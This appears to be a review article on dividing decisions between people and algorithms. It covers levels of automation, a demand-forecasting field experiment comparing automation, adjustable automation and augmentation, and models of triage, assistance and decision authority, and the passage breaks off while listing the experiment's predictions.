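# Automation, adjustable automation and augmentation: how decisions are divided between people and algorithms

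## The three designs and the points at which people can intervene

Organisations increasingly use algorithms for decisions that employees once made alone, such as how much stock to order or whom to lend to. They can let the algorithm run by itself (automation), let people change its work at a few chosen steps (adjustable automation), or have people work with it at every step (augmentation). The choice affects how accurate the decisions are and how much staff time they take, and it determines whether anyone can catch a mistake before it takes effect.

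Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, set out the three designs in this form for a field experiment on demand forecasting, in which a firm predicts sales to plan production and stock. The experiment involved a multinational supplier of consumer goods and one of its main customers, a very large online retailer in China. The forecasting process has six steps, and the designs differ only in which steps people may intervene in.

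### The six steps of a demand forecast

Before the process starts, the retailer sends the supplier its demand indicators for the coming 13 weeks. The supplier adds its own national forecast and its records of what the retailer has bought in the past. Software then takes the data through these steps, one product at a time:

1. Code conversion. The system translates the retailer's forecast codes and looks for missing or mismatched product data. A forecaster can check that the conversion is consistent.
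2. The customer's share of demand. The system works out what percentage of demand for the product belongs to this customer, and how that demand falls across regions and distribution centres. A forecaster can change the percentages to allow for a promotion, a special event or the way a product tends to sell in a particular region.
3. The customer forecast. The system uses that share to produce a forecast for this customer and this product. A forecaster can correct it from knowledge of the product category.
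4. The weighting. The system combines the supplier's internal forecast with the retailer's own, and a set of weights determines how much each one counts. A forecaster can shift the balance because of available inventory, the priority of other customers or an unexpected disruption.
5. Output. The system writes the 13-week forecast in the required format. A forecaster can look for gaps and formatting errors and adjust the result.
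6. Review and release. The forecast goes out to guide production and distribution. A forecaster can make a last change, for instance on a recommendation from marketing.

Under automation, people configure and train the algorithm, then intervene at none of these steps. Under adjustable automation, they intervene at steps 2 and 4, which Revilla and colleagues regard as the main ones. Under augmentation, they intervene at all six.

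The share and the weighting matter most, because the other steps mostly carry numbers forward or tidy them up. In an invented example, the supplier expects to sell 10,000 units nationally and the system puts the retailer's share at 12%, so the internal forecast for this retailer is 1,200 units. The retailer expects 1,600. With equal weights, the final forecast is 1,400. A forecaster who knows of an upcoming sales event might raise the share to 15%, which lifts the internal forecast to 1,500 and the final one to 1,550. If the forecaster also thinks the retailer habitually overestimates, cutting the retailer's weight to a quarter lowers the final forecast to 1,525.

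The forecasters bring contextual information to these steps, meaning relevant facts that they have and the algorithm does not. The 15 forecasters in the study each had more than four years' experience in online retail and their own product categories. They could ask colleagues about a change in marketing strategy, a new way of displaying the product or a decision to route it through another distribution centre. They could also make up for company data that was too coarse or out of date. Intervention points let forecasters add such facts to the forecast. Automation has no intervention points, so a fact missing from the input data cannot affect the result.

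Forecasters could adjust for promotions, but the algorithm's inputs already included scheduled promotions. A forecaster who raises the customer's share because of a promotion that the algorithm has already taken into account will count it twice, so people can add redundant information at an intervention point as easily as new information.

Forecasters can reach an intervention point by responding to a signal from the system or by checking unprompted. Revilla and colleagues allowed for both, except under automation. Signals save effort but direct attention only to problems the system can recognise. Forecasters can find other problems by checking unprompted, although this takes time. The researchers capped the number of products under augmentation because taking part in all six steps created so much extra work.

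### Three questions inside the word "control"

When a manager says that people are "in control" of an algorithm, this can mean at least three things: that people can intervene at many points, that a person makes the final decision, or that nothing happens unless a person acts. These often occur together, which is probably why one term covers them all, but they don't have to.

A system that drafts purchase orders could send each order only after a manager approves it, or send it after an hour unless the manager cancels it. Both versions have a single intervention point, and in both the manager's decision prevails if the manager makes one. If the manager is at lunch for that hour, the approval version sends nothing, while the cancellation version sends an order that nobody has read.

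People can also intervene at many points without having the final say. A forecaster who could correct the first five steps of the demand forecast but could not stop its release would have a lot of influence but no veto. Adjustable automation limits the forecaster in a similar but milder way. The forecaster sets the customer's share and the weights, and the system then completes the forecast. If the weights must lie between zero and one, the final figure must fall between the internal forecast and the retailer's, even if the forecaster believes both are very wrong. The forecaster can move the internal forecast by changing the share, but cannot stop the release.

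| Design | Where people can intervene | Who has the last word | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Nowhere, once they have designed and trained the algorithm | The algorithm | The algorithm's output takes effect |
| Adjustable automation | At a few chosen steps (2 and 4 in the forecast) | The algorithm, working from any values that people have changed | The algorithm's own values stand |
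| Augmentation | At every step | Usually a person | Either the algorithm's output stands, or there is no decision until a person makes one |

The bottom right cell contains two answers because the definition of augmentation does not specify one. Revilla and colleagues describe forecasters making corrections if they saw a need, which suggests that uncorrected figures went on to the next step. In AI assistance, the form of augmentation in which a person sees the algorithm's output and then decides, nothing is decided until the person acts. If the algorithm's output stands by default and the forecaster is too busy to check anything, the organisation gets the same forecast as it would from automation but still pays the forecaster.

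### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers were working on this problem long before machine learning. In an early attempt, the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", so that designers could assign each function to one or the other. Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss (2019), in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations*, point out that the lists led engineers to think about replacing people with machines rather than about work the two might share.

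Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, put a graded scale in place of the two lists. They were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, where a person on the surface supervises a machine that does part of the work by itself. In the version of their scale that later researchers made standard, the ten levels run as follows:

- At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one.
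- At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto and then goes ahead.
- At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to.
- At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

The scale measures different things at different levels. Up to level 4, it grades how much the computer helps a person who still makes the choice. The move from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens if nobody acts, as in the purchase-order example. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. Similar scales have since appeared for self-driving cars and for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

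A ten-point scale also fits a single decision better than a process. The demand forecast under adjustable automation has no single level, because the system converts codes and releases results without human involvement but accepts corrections to the customer's share and the weights. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by dividing a system's work into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. A designer proposes a level for each stage, studies how it affects the performance of the people involved, and then weighs factors such as reliability, cost and safety. This process sets upper and lower limits on automation for each stage.

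The stages of automation map loosely onto the forecast: code conversion is part of acquiring information, the customer's share is part of analysis, the weighting is part of decision, and the release is part of action. In this scheme, adjustable automation highly automates the first and last stages, and people can intervene in between.

The distinction between the stages matters in practice. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that automating the two information stages can improve on unaided human performance even when the automation is only 70% reliable. Automating decisions and actions is riskier, because the person has to accept or reject the machine's choice, and gets it wrong if they trust the machine more or less than its reliability warrants. A person also has more room to reconsider after a poor summary of the data than after a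 poor recommendation.

According to Mackeprang and colleagues, Sidney Dekker and David Woods object to the framework because lists of levels treat automation as substitution, as though a machine could take over one step in a fixed workflow and leave the other steps unchanged. Parasuraman and colleagues, however, themselves wrote that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. A more damaging objection is that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions fit poorly with what observers see there. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with the human-factors researcher David Kaber on both points in their reply to him. Levels and stages are useful for describing a design but much less reliable for predicting how well it will work.

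The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman made a more basic objection. He rejected the assumption, implied by a scale from full human control to full computer control, that more automation always means less human control. He argued that the two are separate dimensions and that a good design can be high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically, but the user still chooses what to photograph and when.

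The forecasting study fits his picture rather well. Revilla and colleagues used the same forecasting method for every product, whichever design it fell under, so the automation stayed constant and only people's access to it varied. Augmentation gave the forecasters more control without making the algorithm any less capable. But it also took up their time, which a two-dimensional picture can leave out. People who don't have that time can't use the control they are given.

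### Designs in which the level itself changes

Several terms sound like "adjustable automation" but mean something else. In robotics, for example, "adjustable autonomy" means that a robot's degree of independence can change while it works. An operator might let a remote robot find its own way across open ground and then steer it by hand through a doorway.

Human-factors researchers also distinguish such systems by who changes the level of automation. Zhou and Liao (2022), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, describe "adaptable" automation as a system in which the operator invokes or removes higher levels of automation. An "adaptive" system changes its own level in response to the surroundings, the operator's condition or how well the task is going. Adaptable automation relies on operators to know when they need help,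 but Zhou and Liao note that people tend to be overconfident about their own performance. They proposed an adaptive alarm for hazards on construction sites that would lower its alert threshold when an operator's brain activity, recorded through scalp electrodes, suggested that the operator was not recognising the hazards.

A system can adapt without taking over any decisions. Akash and colleagues had people search simulated buildings with the help of a robot that recommended light or heavy armour. Their controller left every choice to the person but changed how much information the screen showed, based on estimates of the person's trust and workload. It made these estimates from how often the person agreed with the robot and how long they took to respond.

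In adjustable automation, as Revilla and colleagues define it, the designers choose the steps at which people may intervene. People adjust the numbers that pass through those steps, but they do not change how much of the process is automatic. Each product in the study kept its design for the full 50 weeks.

Driving supplies a case that does not fit the table at all. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, review cars in which the driver and an automatic controller steer at the same moment. In the simplest scheme the command that reaches the wheels is

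u = λh + (1 − λ)c

where h is the driver's input, c is the controller's, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the driver steers alone and at λ = 0 the controller does. At any value in between, the driver is intervening continuously, which makes this augmentation, yet neither party has the last word on any particular movement. The weight can stay fixed, or it can change during the trip, by hand or automatically, and in that case the design is adaptable or adaptive as well.

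### What other authors mean by "augmentation"

"Augmentation" is an older term than "adjustable automation" and has a looser meaning. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart used "augmenting human intellect" to mean making people more capable, regardless of how many steps of a process they could intervene in. Much of the management literature keeps his hopeful tone.

Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, examined three influential business books that recommend augmentation over automation, one with the slogan "don't automate, augment". Much as the books do, they define automation as a machine taking over a human task, and augmentation as people collaborating closely with a machine to perform a task. But they argue that managers cannot neatly separate the two and choose one.

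Their argument depends on following a task over time. They accept that a firm has to choose between automation and augmentation for a given task at a given time. If the firm knows the rules of the task, it can write them into software and automate. For most managerial tasks nobody can state the rules, so the firm has to start with augmentation, in which experts work with a learning system to find them. The experts supply examples, throw out spurious correlations and judge each new version of the model. If the model becomes good enough, the firm no longer needs the experts for that task and can automate it.

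At the bank JP Morgan Chase, for example, experienced human-resources managers spent a year working with an AI system to identify what predicts a job candidate's later performance, and to remove predictors that were statistically biased or socially objectionable. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates, hoping to make it fairer, more consistent and faster.

How far this undermines the distinction depends on when one starts classifying the system. Revilla and colleagues count configuring and training the algorithm as the design stage of automation. By their definition, the bank's year of joint work could be preparation for an automated system rather than augmentation. The case does show that how a firm divides a task this year is a poor guide to how it will divide it next year, but not that an observer on a particular day would have trouble telling which design was in use. Isaza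 and Cepa (2026) also study change over time in *Automation and augmentation*, which follows five robotization projects at one chemical company to see how employees' tasks change while the firm automates and augments them.

Advocates of "human-centred AI", a school of design that includes Shneiderman, add the condition that people keep the leading role and the ultimate authority. Xu (2026) insists on this in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, and contrasts augmenting people with replacing them. Members of the school still disagree about whether an AI system should count as a teammate or only as a tool. Shneiderman worries that calling AI systems teammates will weaken human oversight.

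So Xu's usage depends on who has final authority, while Revilla and colleagues' depends on how many steps people can intervene in. The two can therefore classify the same system differently. If software does all the work and a person approves the result at the end, the person has final authority but only one intervention point. Xu could call that augmentation, but by the number of steps it is much closer to adjustable automation.

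### Matching the arrangement to the decision

*Designing AI Systems With Human-Machine Teams* (Saenz, Revilla and Simón, 2020) draws on more than 20 case studies of companies to offer two criteria for choosing a design. The first is how open the decision process is. In a closed process, the designers have considered all the relevant variables and there are set rules for framing the decision. In an open process, some problems are ill-defined and some variables may be unknown in advance. The second criterion is risk, which combines the severity of a failure with its likelihood. The two criteria yield four arrangements, each with a name for the human role.

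When the process is closed and the risk is low, the person acts as a foreman. In warehouses that use GreyOrange's robots, for example, the location, speed and type of product are known, and the vehicles operate autonomously while the warehouse operator makes occasional adjustments. When the process is closed but mistakes would be serious, the person acts as a sentinel, who steps in only when the machine cannot handle something. Saenz and colleagues cite Amazon's plans for delivery drones, which might fly largely by themselves over thinly populated areas but need more human support over densely populated ones.

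When a process is open and the risk is low, the person acts as a coach, who watches the outcomes and improves the system with new parameters but does not interrupt it while it runs smoothly. For example, the marketing agency Qoints used machine learning to predict which social-media influencers would draw attention to a product. When a process is open and the risk is high, as in radiology, the person is a companion who works with the system throughout and keeps final authority, because a patient's health depends on many things that nobody has coded into the algorithm.

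These roles only partly match the three later designs. The foreman is close to automation and the companion to augmentation. The sentinel and the coach both sit in between, but a sentinel acts during the operation and a coach mostly between rounds. Saenz and colleagues use the related term "authority balance" for the question of who has final control and when. Correcting a bad outcome afterwards may be enough when the risk is low, but someone has to be able to act at once when it is high.

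The scheme is a sensible way to sort cases, but the cases illustrate it without testing it. The Amazon example was a plan, and the article does not compare the performance of the four arrangements. For the 2023 experiment, Revilla and Saenz, working with different co-authors, replaced openness and risk with two measurable factors: demand uncertainty, judged by how recently the product had launched, and how far ahead demand was forecast.

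The change of criteria matters because openness, in the 2020 scheme, is a reason to involve people more, whereas uncertainty, in the 2023 study, was a reason to involve them less. People in that study did help most with long-range forecasts for established products. Both criteria can be right, because people may or may not have the information that the algorithm lacks. Sometimes a person knows of something relevant, such as a change of marketing plan, and then an intervention point is worth having. With a product that launched last month, the missing information may be how much customers will like it, which the forecaster does not know either.

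## Models of which cases to automate, which to assist and which to leave to people

Suppose a person sees an algorithm's output before deciding, weighs it correctly, has unlimited time and wants what the organisation wants. That person can copy the output when it is better than their own guess and ignore it when it is worse, so their decision will be at least as accurate as either guess alone. Automating the decision would then save labour but not improve accuracy, so anyone who argues for automation on grounds of accuracy has to explain which of these conditions fails.

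Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, measure the value of a piece of information by how far it could reduce the expected loss, or average penalty for errors, if someone used it as well as possible. This value cannot be negative, because the person can always ignore the information. An algorithm's value as an assistant is how much further it could reduce the expected loss, given what the person already knows. This may be much larger or much smaller than its value when it works alone.

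In one example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an algorithm each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the same patient from unrelated evidence, the chance is 83%, which is far more likely to justify treatment. But even an accurate algorithm may add almost nothing if it only summarises an X-ray that an expert has just read.

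To combine the two flags correctly, the doctor has to know how reliable each one is and how often they are wrong together, which people rarely know. Amin and colleagues cite a result by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that no method, even one run by a computer, is guaranteed to improve on both sets of predictions without data on how they vary together, except under restrictive conditions.

### Counting the same evidence twice

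Forecasters who count a scheduled promotion twice show what economists call correlation neglect. People treat two sources as independent when both draw on the same evidence, so they mistake the sources' agreement for confirmation.

Amin and colleagues show that the gain from assistance equals the value of the algorithm's new information minus a penalty for misuse. The penalty depends on how far the person's decision is from the ideal one. When it is larger than the value of the information, the person makes worse decisions with the algorithm's output than without it. This result holds for squared error and several other standard measures of loss.

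To study correlation neglect, they imagine a person and an AI system estimating the same quantity from a common pool of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The precision of an estimate, τ, is the inverse of its variance, so a higher τ means less noise. With τ₀ for what everyone knew at the start, τ_H for the person and τ_A for the AI, the expected squared errors are:

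- person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- person who sees the AI's estimate and wrongly treats it as independent: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The last term is the penalty for the overlap. The table gives the values of these formulas, and of the one for an ideal reasoner, when τ₀ and τ_H both equal 1 and the overlap is 0.67. Lower numbers are better.

| Precision of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person who double-counts | Ideal reasoner |
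|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.511 | 0.491 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

The weakest AI makes an ordinary person's decisions slightly worse, so the organisation should withhold its output. With the middle AI, the assisted person does better than either the person or the AI alone. The strongest AI does better alone than with an ordinary person, although an ideal reasoner could still improve on it slightly.

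How much of this pattern appears depends on the overlap. If the person already knows fewer than half of the AI's clues, assistance helps however weak the AI is. Above one half, assistance from a weak AI does harm. Above a higher threshold (0.75 with these numbers), assistance is never the best choice, and the organisation should use either the person or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate.

Amin and colleagues call automation "inevitable" if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. That seems too strong even within their own set-up, because the AI can use only the clues it has access to. If much of the useful information never enters a database, the AI may never become accurate enough to work alone. They also leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to future research, so a hospital or a retailer can't yet use the thresholds to decide what to do. Their practical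 advice is more usable. They recommend training AI to predict what people miss, rather than what they already know, and designing screens that separate new information from old.

### When checking costs more than it is worth

A person can rely too much on an algorithm even when they know exactly how good it is. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), the person sees a recommendation and either accepts it or works the problem out, which takes effort.

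Suppose an employee earns £1 for every correct answer, is right 85% of the time when working unaided, and has an AI that is right 80% of the time. Solving a problem unaided earns the employee an average of five pence more than accepting the AI's answer. If the extra five pence isn't worth the effort to the employee, they accept the AI's answer, and accuracy falls from 85% to 80%. The employee's reasoning is sound, so training them to judge the AI better would not help. The paper instead proposes a bonus for independent decisions to give the employee a reason to make the effort.

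However, the organisation may not want that effort on every case. If the employee is only slightly more accurate than the AI on one problem but much more accurate on another, the employee's time is better spent on the second. Deciding how to allocate that time is a separate problem from deciding how to combine two opinions.

### Spending human effort where it does most good

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treat the choice as one of triage. The algorithm decides some cases alone and people decide the rest, an arrangement known as selective automation. The effort that people save on the automated cases can go into the others. The planner's task is to

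minimise Σ g(x) over the cases in S + Σ f(x, kₓ) over the cases in T,

subject to Σ kₓ ≤ B over the cases in T. The symbols mean the following:

- x is a single case, and U is the set of all cases.
- S is the set of cases that the algorithm decides alone. T is the set that people decide. Every case in U belongs to exactly one of them.
- g(x) is the loss from the algorithm's error on case x.
- kₓ is the amount of human effort spent on case x, such as the number of doctors who look at it or the minutes they take.
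- f(x, kₓ) is the loss that remains after people have spent that effort on the case.
- B is the total human effort available.

The two extreme solutions are full automation, where S contains every case, and doing without the algorithm, where T does. A planner who compares only the average errors of people and the algorithm ignores all the solutions in between.

The planner doesn't know g and f in advance and has to estimate them. Raghu and colleagues did this for photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage caused by high blood sugar. One neural network judged whether each patient needed a specialist. A second predicted where that network would be wrong, and a third predicted where doctors would be wrong. The researchers ranked the photographs by predicted human error minus predicted algorithmic error, gave those at the top of the list to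 the algorithm, and divided the doctors evenly among the rest. If there are enough doctors for one per photograph and the algorithm takes half the photographs, each remaining photograph gets two doctors.

The results were checked against a diagnosis that several doctors had agreed on after discussion. Individual doctors had an error rate of about 5.5%. Full automation lowered this to 4%, and optimal triage lowered it to about 3.5%. The algorithm was better on average, but doctors were less likely to err on about 5% of the photographs. Extra opinions also made the doctors more accurate on the cases they kept.

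A much simpler method also beat both extremes, though by less. It ranks cases by m(x)(1 − m(x)), where m(x) is the algorithm's estimated probability that the patient needs a specialist. This value is largest when m(x) is one half, so doctors get the cases on which the algorithm is least certain. The method needs no extra networks, but it ignores whether doctors will also find those cases hard.

Some planners will regard a machine's error as worse than a doctor's, perhaps because it is harder to notice and correct. They can multiply the algorithm's part of the loss by a factor greater than one. Raghu and colleagues found that the algorithm made no errors on one group of photographs, 44% of the total. Its loss on that group stays at zero whatever the factor, so even a large factor would not rule out automation altogether.

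I would not lean too hard on that 44%.

The researchers used predictions to rank the photographs, but chose the cut-off by looking at where the errors began. A clinic would have to set its cut-off before it knew the answers, and a perfect record on one set of photographs does not guarantee the same on the next. The researchers also calculated the gain from extra doctors by averaging grades the doctors had already given, rather than by observing a hospital that had reorganised its work.

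Even so, the direction of the result is convincing, and there is probably more to gain. Triage did much better when the researchers ranked the photographs by the true difference in error rates, which no clinic could know, than when they used their predictions. They suggest that predicting who will be wrong may now improve results more than making the diagnosis slightly more accurate.

### Adding assistance as a third option

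*Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) lets the planner choose among automation, assistance and a person alone for each task. Raghu and colleagues, by contrast, did not need to assume that doctors saw the algorithm's output. In the 2025 paper, the best choice depends on two kinds of complementarity. Between-task complementarity means that people are better at some tasks and the algorithm at others. Within-task complementarity means that a person and an algorithm do better together on the same task than either does alone.

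For a single task, let p be the AI's chance of being right and h the person's. Let r be the chance that correct advice rescues a person who would otherwise have been wrong, and w the chance that wrong advice misleads a person who would otherwise have been right. The assisted person's accuracy is then

p[h + r(1 − h)] + (1 − p)(1 − w)h.

The first part covers correct advice and the second covers wrong advice. Fügener and colleagues compare this with p and h using odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. R is the AI's odds divided by the person's.

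- Assistance beats the person alone if R is greater than w/r.
- Automation beats assistance if R is greater than (1 − w)/(1 − r).

Suppose people take correct advice 60% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time. Assistance is then the best choice when R is between 0.67 and 1.5. For a person who is right 70% of the time, this means the AI's accuracy must be between about 61% and 78%. If people become better at telling good advice from bad, and take correct advice 80% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, that range widens to between about 37% and 90%. This is why within-task complementarity favours augmentation. If people take wrong advice as readily as correct advice, the range disappears, and the planner should use either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate.

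Between-task complementarity affects R instead. Fügener and colleagues illustrate it with two groups of people. In the low-complementarity group, tasks that are hard for the AI are also hard for people, whose accuracy is 0.1 + 0.8p. In the high-complementarity group, people's accuracy is 0.4 + 0.2p, so it changes little from task to task.

On a task where the AI is right 70% of the time, the low group scores 66% and the high group 54%. At the 60% and 40% rates above, the planner should assist the low group but automate the task for the high group. On a task where the AI is right 30% of the time, the groups score 34% and 46%, and the planner should still assist the low group but let the high group work unaided. High between-task complementarity therefore narrows the range of tasks on which people should be assisted, with more easy tasks automated and more hard ones left to people.

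Automation makes sense for more tasks if the people it frees can do useful work elsewhere. In the low group, people never beat the AI by more than ten percentage points on any task. If an hour of freed time is worth that much on other work, the planner should not leave any task to a person working alone.

The formula multiplies the two chances together as though the AI's and the person's mistakes on a given task were unrelated, an assumption that Amin and colleagues dropped.

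### What the image data showed

Fügener and colleagues checked the framework with a 2019 experiment in which people recruited online sorted 100 images into ten classes, such as breeds of dog, for five cents per correct answer. An image-recognition network classified 77 of the images correctly. One group of 146 people worked alone, and another of 160 saw the network's recommendations.

The researchers used the network's confidence on each image to estimate how accurate people would be, with and without advice. They then worked out the best use of a staff large enough to give each image one person. The 64 images on which the network was most confident were automated, the next 16 each went to one person with advice, and the last 20 each went to four or five people without advice.

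The regressions behind this result help explain why the hard images went to people without advice. For an image on which the network's confidence is 30%, they predict that one unaided person will be right about 53% of the time and a group of five about 71%. With advice, both one person and a group of five will be right about 46% of the time. Presumably the advised people all see the same wrong recommendation, so pooling their answers does not cancel the error. An organisation that wants an independent second opinion on a hard case may have to hide the algorithm's output from the people it asks.

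The table shows the percentage-point gain in accuracy over one unaided person per image. Every row except the main analysis uses a subgroup the researchers chose to vary one condition.

| Analysis | Automate everything | Assist everything | Divide the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 8.9 | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| Low between-task complementarity | 9.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| High between-task complementarity | 8.3 | 15.1 | 24.0 |
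| Low within-task complementarity | 9.5 | 9.3 | 17.5 |
| High within-task complementarity | 8.3 | 14.3 | 18.6 |
| AI worse than people | −8.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| AI better than people | 25.9 | 21.5 | 25.6 |

Dividing the work between people and AI usually helps a great deal. However, full automation did slightly better than the supposedly optimal split when between-task complementarity was low or the AI was clearly better than the people, probably because the split relied on imperfect estimates of accuracy.

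Assistance also contributed less than the three-part pattern suggests. In the main analysis, Fügener and colleagues attribute 16.9 points of the gain to substituting AI for people, 3.0 to reallocating the people and −0.4 to assistance itself. Assistance added about six points where within-task complementarity was high. They also used data from a third group of 152 people, who saw how certain the network was. These people followed wrong advice less often, but they also followed correct advice slightly less often, and their overall accuracy barely changed.

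The experiment used an old network, a narrow task and people with no special expertise, so its exact split of 64, 16 and 20 will not carry over to other work. An organisation can still apply the reasoning behind the split if it can tell in advance which group each case belongs to.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An insurer has to approve or refuse 300 claims a week, and its assessors have 100 hours. A claim takes an assessor half an hour, with or without the AI's recommendation, so they can read 200 claims. There are 100 claims of each kind, and the insurer knows these accuracies from past audits:

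| Kind of claim | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 97% | 92% | 96% |
| Mixed | 80% | 80% | 88% |
| Unusual | 55% | 75% | 70% |

If the insurer automates every claim, it gets 232 right and uses no assessor time. If it picks 200 claims at random for assisted review and automates the rest, it gets about 247 right. If it automates the routine claims, assists on the mixed ones and leaves the unusual ones to assessors, it gets 97 + 88 + 75 = 260 right in the same 100 hours. Assisted review of every claim would take 150 hours and get only 254 right, because assessors would sometimes override good recommendations on routine claims and follow bad ones on unusual claims.

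If the budget fell to 50 hours, the assessors should spend them on the unusual claims, where they would add 20 correct decisions, compared with eight on the mixed claims. The insurer would then automate the mixed claims, even though assistance makes decisions on them more accurate. With the full 100 hours, it could give each unusual claim a second assessor instead of assisting on the mixed claims. This would be better if it raised accuracy on the unusual claims from 75% to more than 83%.

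These results depend on sorting the claims correctly. If 20 unusual claims look routine and go to the AI, and 20 routine claims go to the assessors instead, the number of correct decisions drops from 260 to 255. The insurer then loses five of the 13 correct decisions it had gained over random review.

### Who should have the final say

The insurer's table treats the assessors' accuracy as fixed, but assessors may check a claim less carefully when they know a good AI is also checking it. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this response by adapting Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's model of authority within firms.

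An organisation is choosing a project without knowing what each one is worth. Its best project is worth B to it, but the employee prefers a different one, which is worth only αB to the organisation, where α lies between 0 and 1. Similarly, the employee gets b from their own favourite and βb from the organisation's. Choosing without more information is so risky that both would rather do nothing. The employee can put in effort e, at a cost that rises with e, to learn the projects' values with probability e. The AI identifies them with probability E at no extra cost and recommends the organisation's favourite.

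If the AI has authority, its choice stands whenever it has found one, and the employee's matters only when it has not. If the employee has authority, the order is reversed. The organisation can expect:

- under AI authority: EB + (1 − E)eαB
- under human authority: eαB + (1 − e)EB

Under AI authority, the employee's effort is wasted whenever the AI finds an answer, so the benefit from a little more effort is (1 − E)b. Under human authority, the employee can always use what they find, but the AI offers a fallback worth βb if they find nothing, so the benefit is (1 − βE)b. Both expressions fall as E rises, so a better AI weakens the incentive to gather information whoever has authority. The employee works at least as hard under human authority, because β is at most 1.

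The employee's loss of effort can outweigh the AI's help. This example uses the simple effort cost from Athey and colleagues, e²/2, with b = 1 and invented values of 0.9 for α and β and 100 for B. Without an AI, the employee finds out everything and the organisation gets 90. With an AI that succeeds 30% of the time, effort under AI authority falls to 0.7 and the organisation gets about 74. Human authority does no better in this case. The organisation is better off with an AI only if the AI succeeds more than about 89% of the time.

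This result depends on how much the employee finds out unaided. If the employee finds out everything, the AI has nothing to add at first. If b is 0.5 instead, the unaided employee succeeds only half the time, and the same 30% AI raises the organisation's payoff from 45 to about 52. The model shows that a better algorithm can make decisions worse, not that it usually will. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua has since tested the prediction about effort in an experiment with recruiters.

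Athey and colleagues find that the AI should always have authority if E is at least as large as α, because the employee's goals are then too far from the organisation's to make extra effort worthwhile. Human authority makes sense when the employee's goals are close to the organisation's and having authority makes the employee work much harder.

They also conclude, more oddly, that an organisation may do better with an AI that is less reliable than the best one available, because employees will not count on it. It may even do better with what they call an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations employees dislike so much that they search harder to avoid them. Neither conclusion is attractive as management advice. The model considers only the allocation of authority, not other ways to motivate people, and the bonus for independent decisions in *When Thinking Pays Off* seems a more sensible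 way to get the same effort.

### Fitting the algorithm and the process to the division of work

If people will handle some of the cases, the algorithm that is most accurate across all cases may not be the best one to build. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) models a person who decides which cases to hand to a machine but cannot tell all of them apart. For example, an insurance assessor might know that a claim is for water damage but not whether a pipe burst or a river flooded, and so must hand over both kinds of claim or neither.

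If the person delegates each category to whichever party is better at it, the team does at least as well as either would alone, since delegating everything or nothing is always an option. But the machine that performs best alone is generally not the best one to delegate to. Its accuracy on categories the person keeps doesn't help the team, so the designer should trade some of it for accuracy on the categories the person will hand over. The resulting machine would do worse on a standard test, but the team could do much better with it.

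The models above also treat cases as separate, but a decision such as a demand forecast involves several steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can do each step manually, with AI assistance, or as part of a "chain" of neighbouring steps that AI carries out without a break. It shows that when steps can be chained, giving each one to the person or AI with the comparative advantage in it can be a mistake.

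When a person does a step in the middle of an automated chain, the work has to be handed over twice, to the person and back to the software. In the demand forecast, a forecaster might be slightly better than the software at converting product codes. The firm could still be right to automate that step, because otherwise the rest of the forecast would have to wait for the forecaster to finish.

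## A retail forecasting experiment that compared all three designs

The models in the previous section start from known accuracies for people and the algorithm on each kind of case. Revilla and colleagues set out to measure these accuracies for demand forecasts by running all three designs side by side in a real company. They found that people improved the forecasts for some products and made them worse for others, though the pattern is less consistent than the paper's conclusions suggest.

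The experiment ran for 50 weeks, ending in April 2020, and covered 1,888 products that the supplier sold through the online retailer. The researchers randomly assigned each product to a design: 873 to automation, 746 to adjustable automation and 269 to augmentation. The augmentation group is small because of the cap on workload. All products had the same algorithm, which combined a neural network with a standard statistical method for time series. The 15 forecasters did not know the purpose of the study, but they knew that the company was recording their changes to improve the system.

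### What the researchers expected

Revilla and colleagues expected the best design to depend on how uncertain demand was and how far ahead the forecast looked. They counted a product as new, and its demand as uncertain, if it had launched within the previous six months. About 27% of the products were new by this definition, and the rest were established. The short forecasts covered two weeks and the long ones 13. They made four predictions:

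- For new products, more intervention makes forecasts less accurate.
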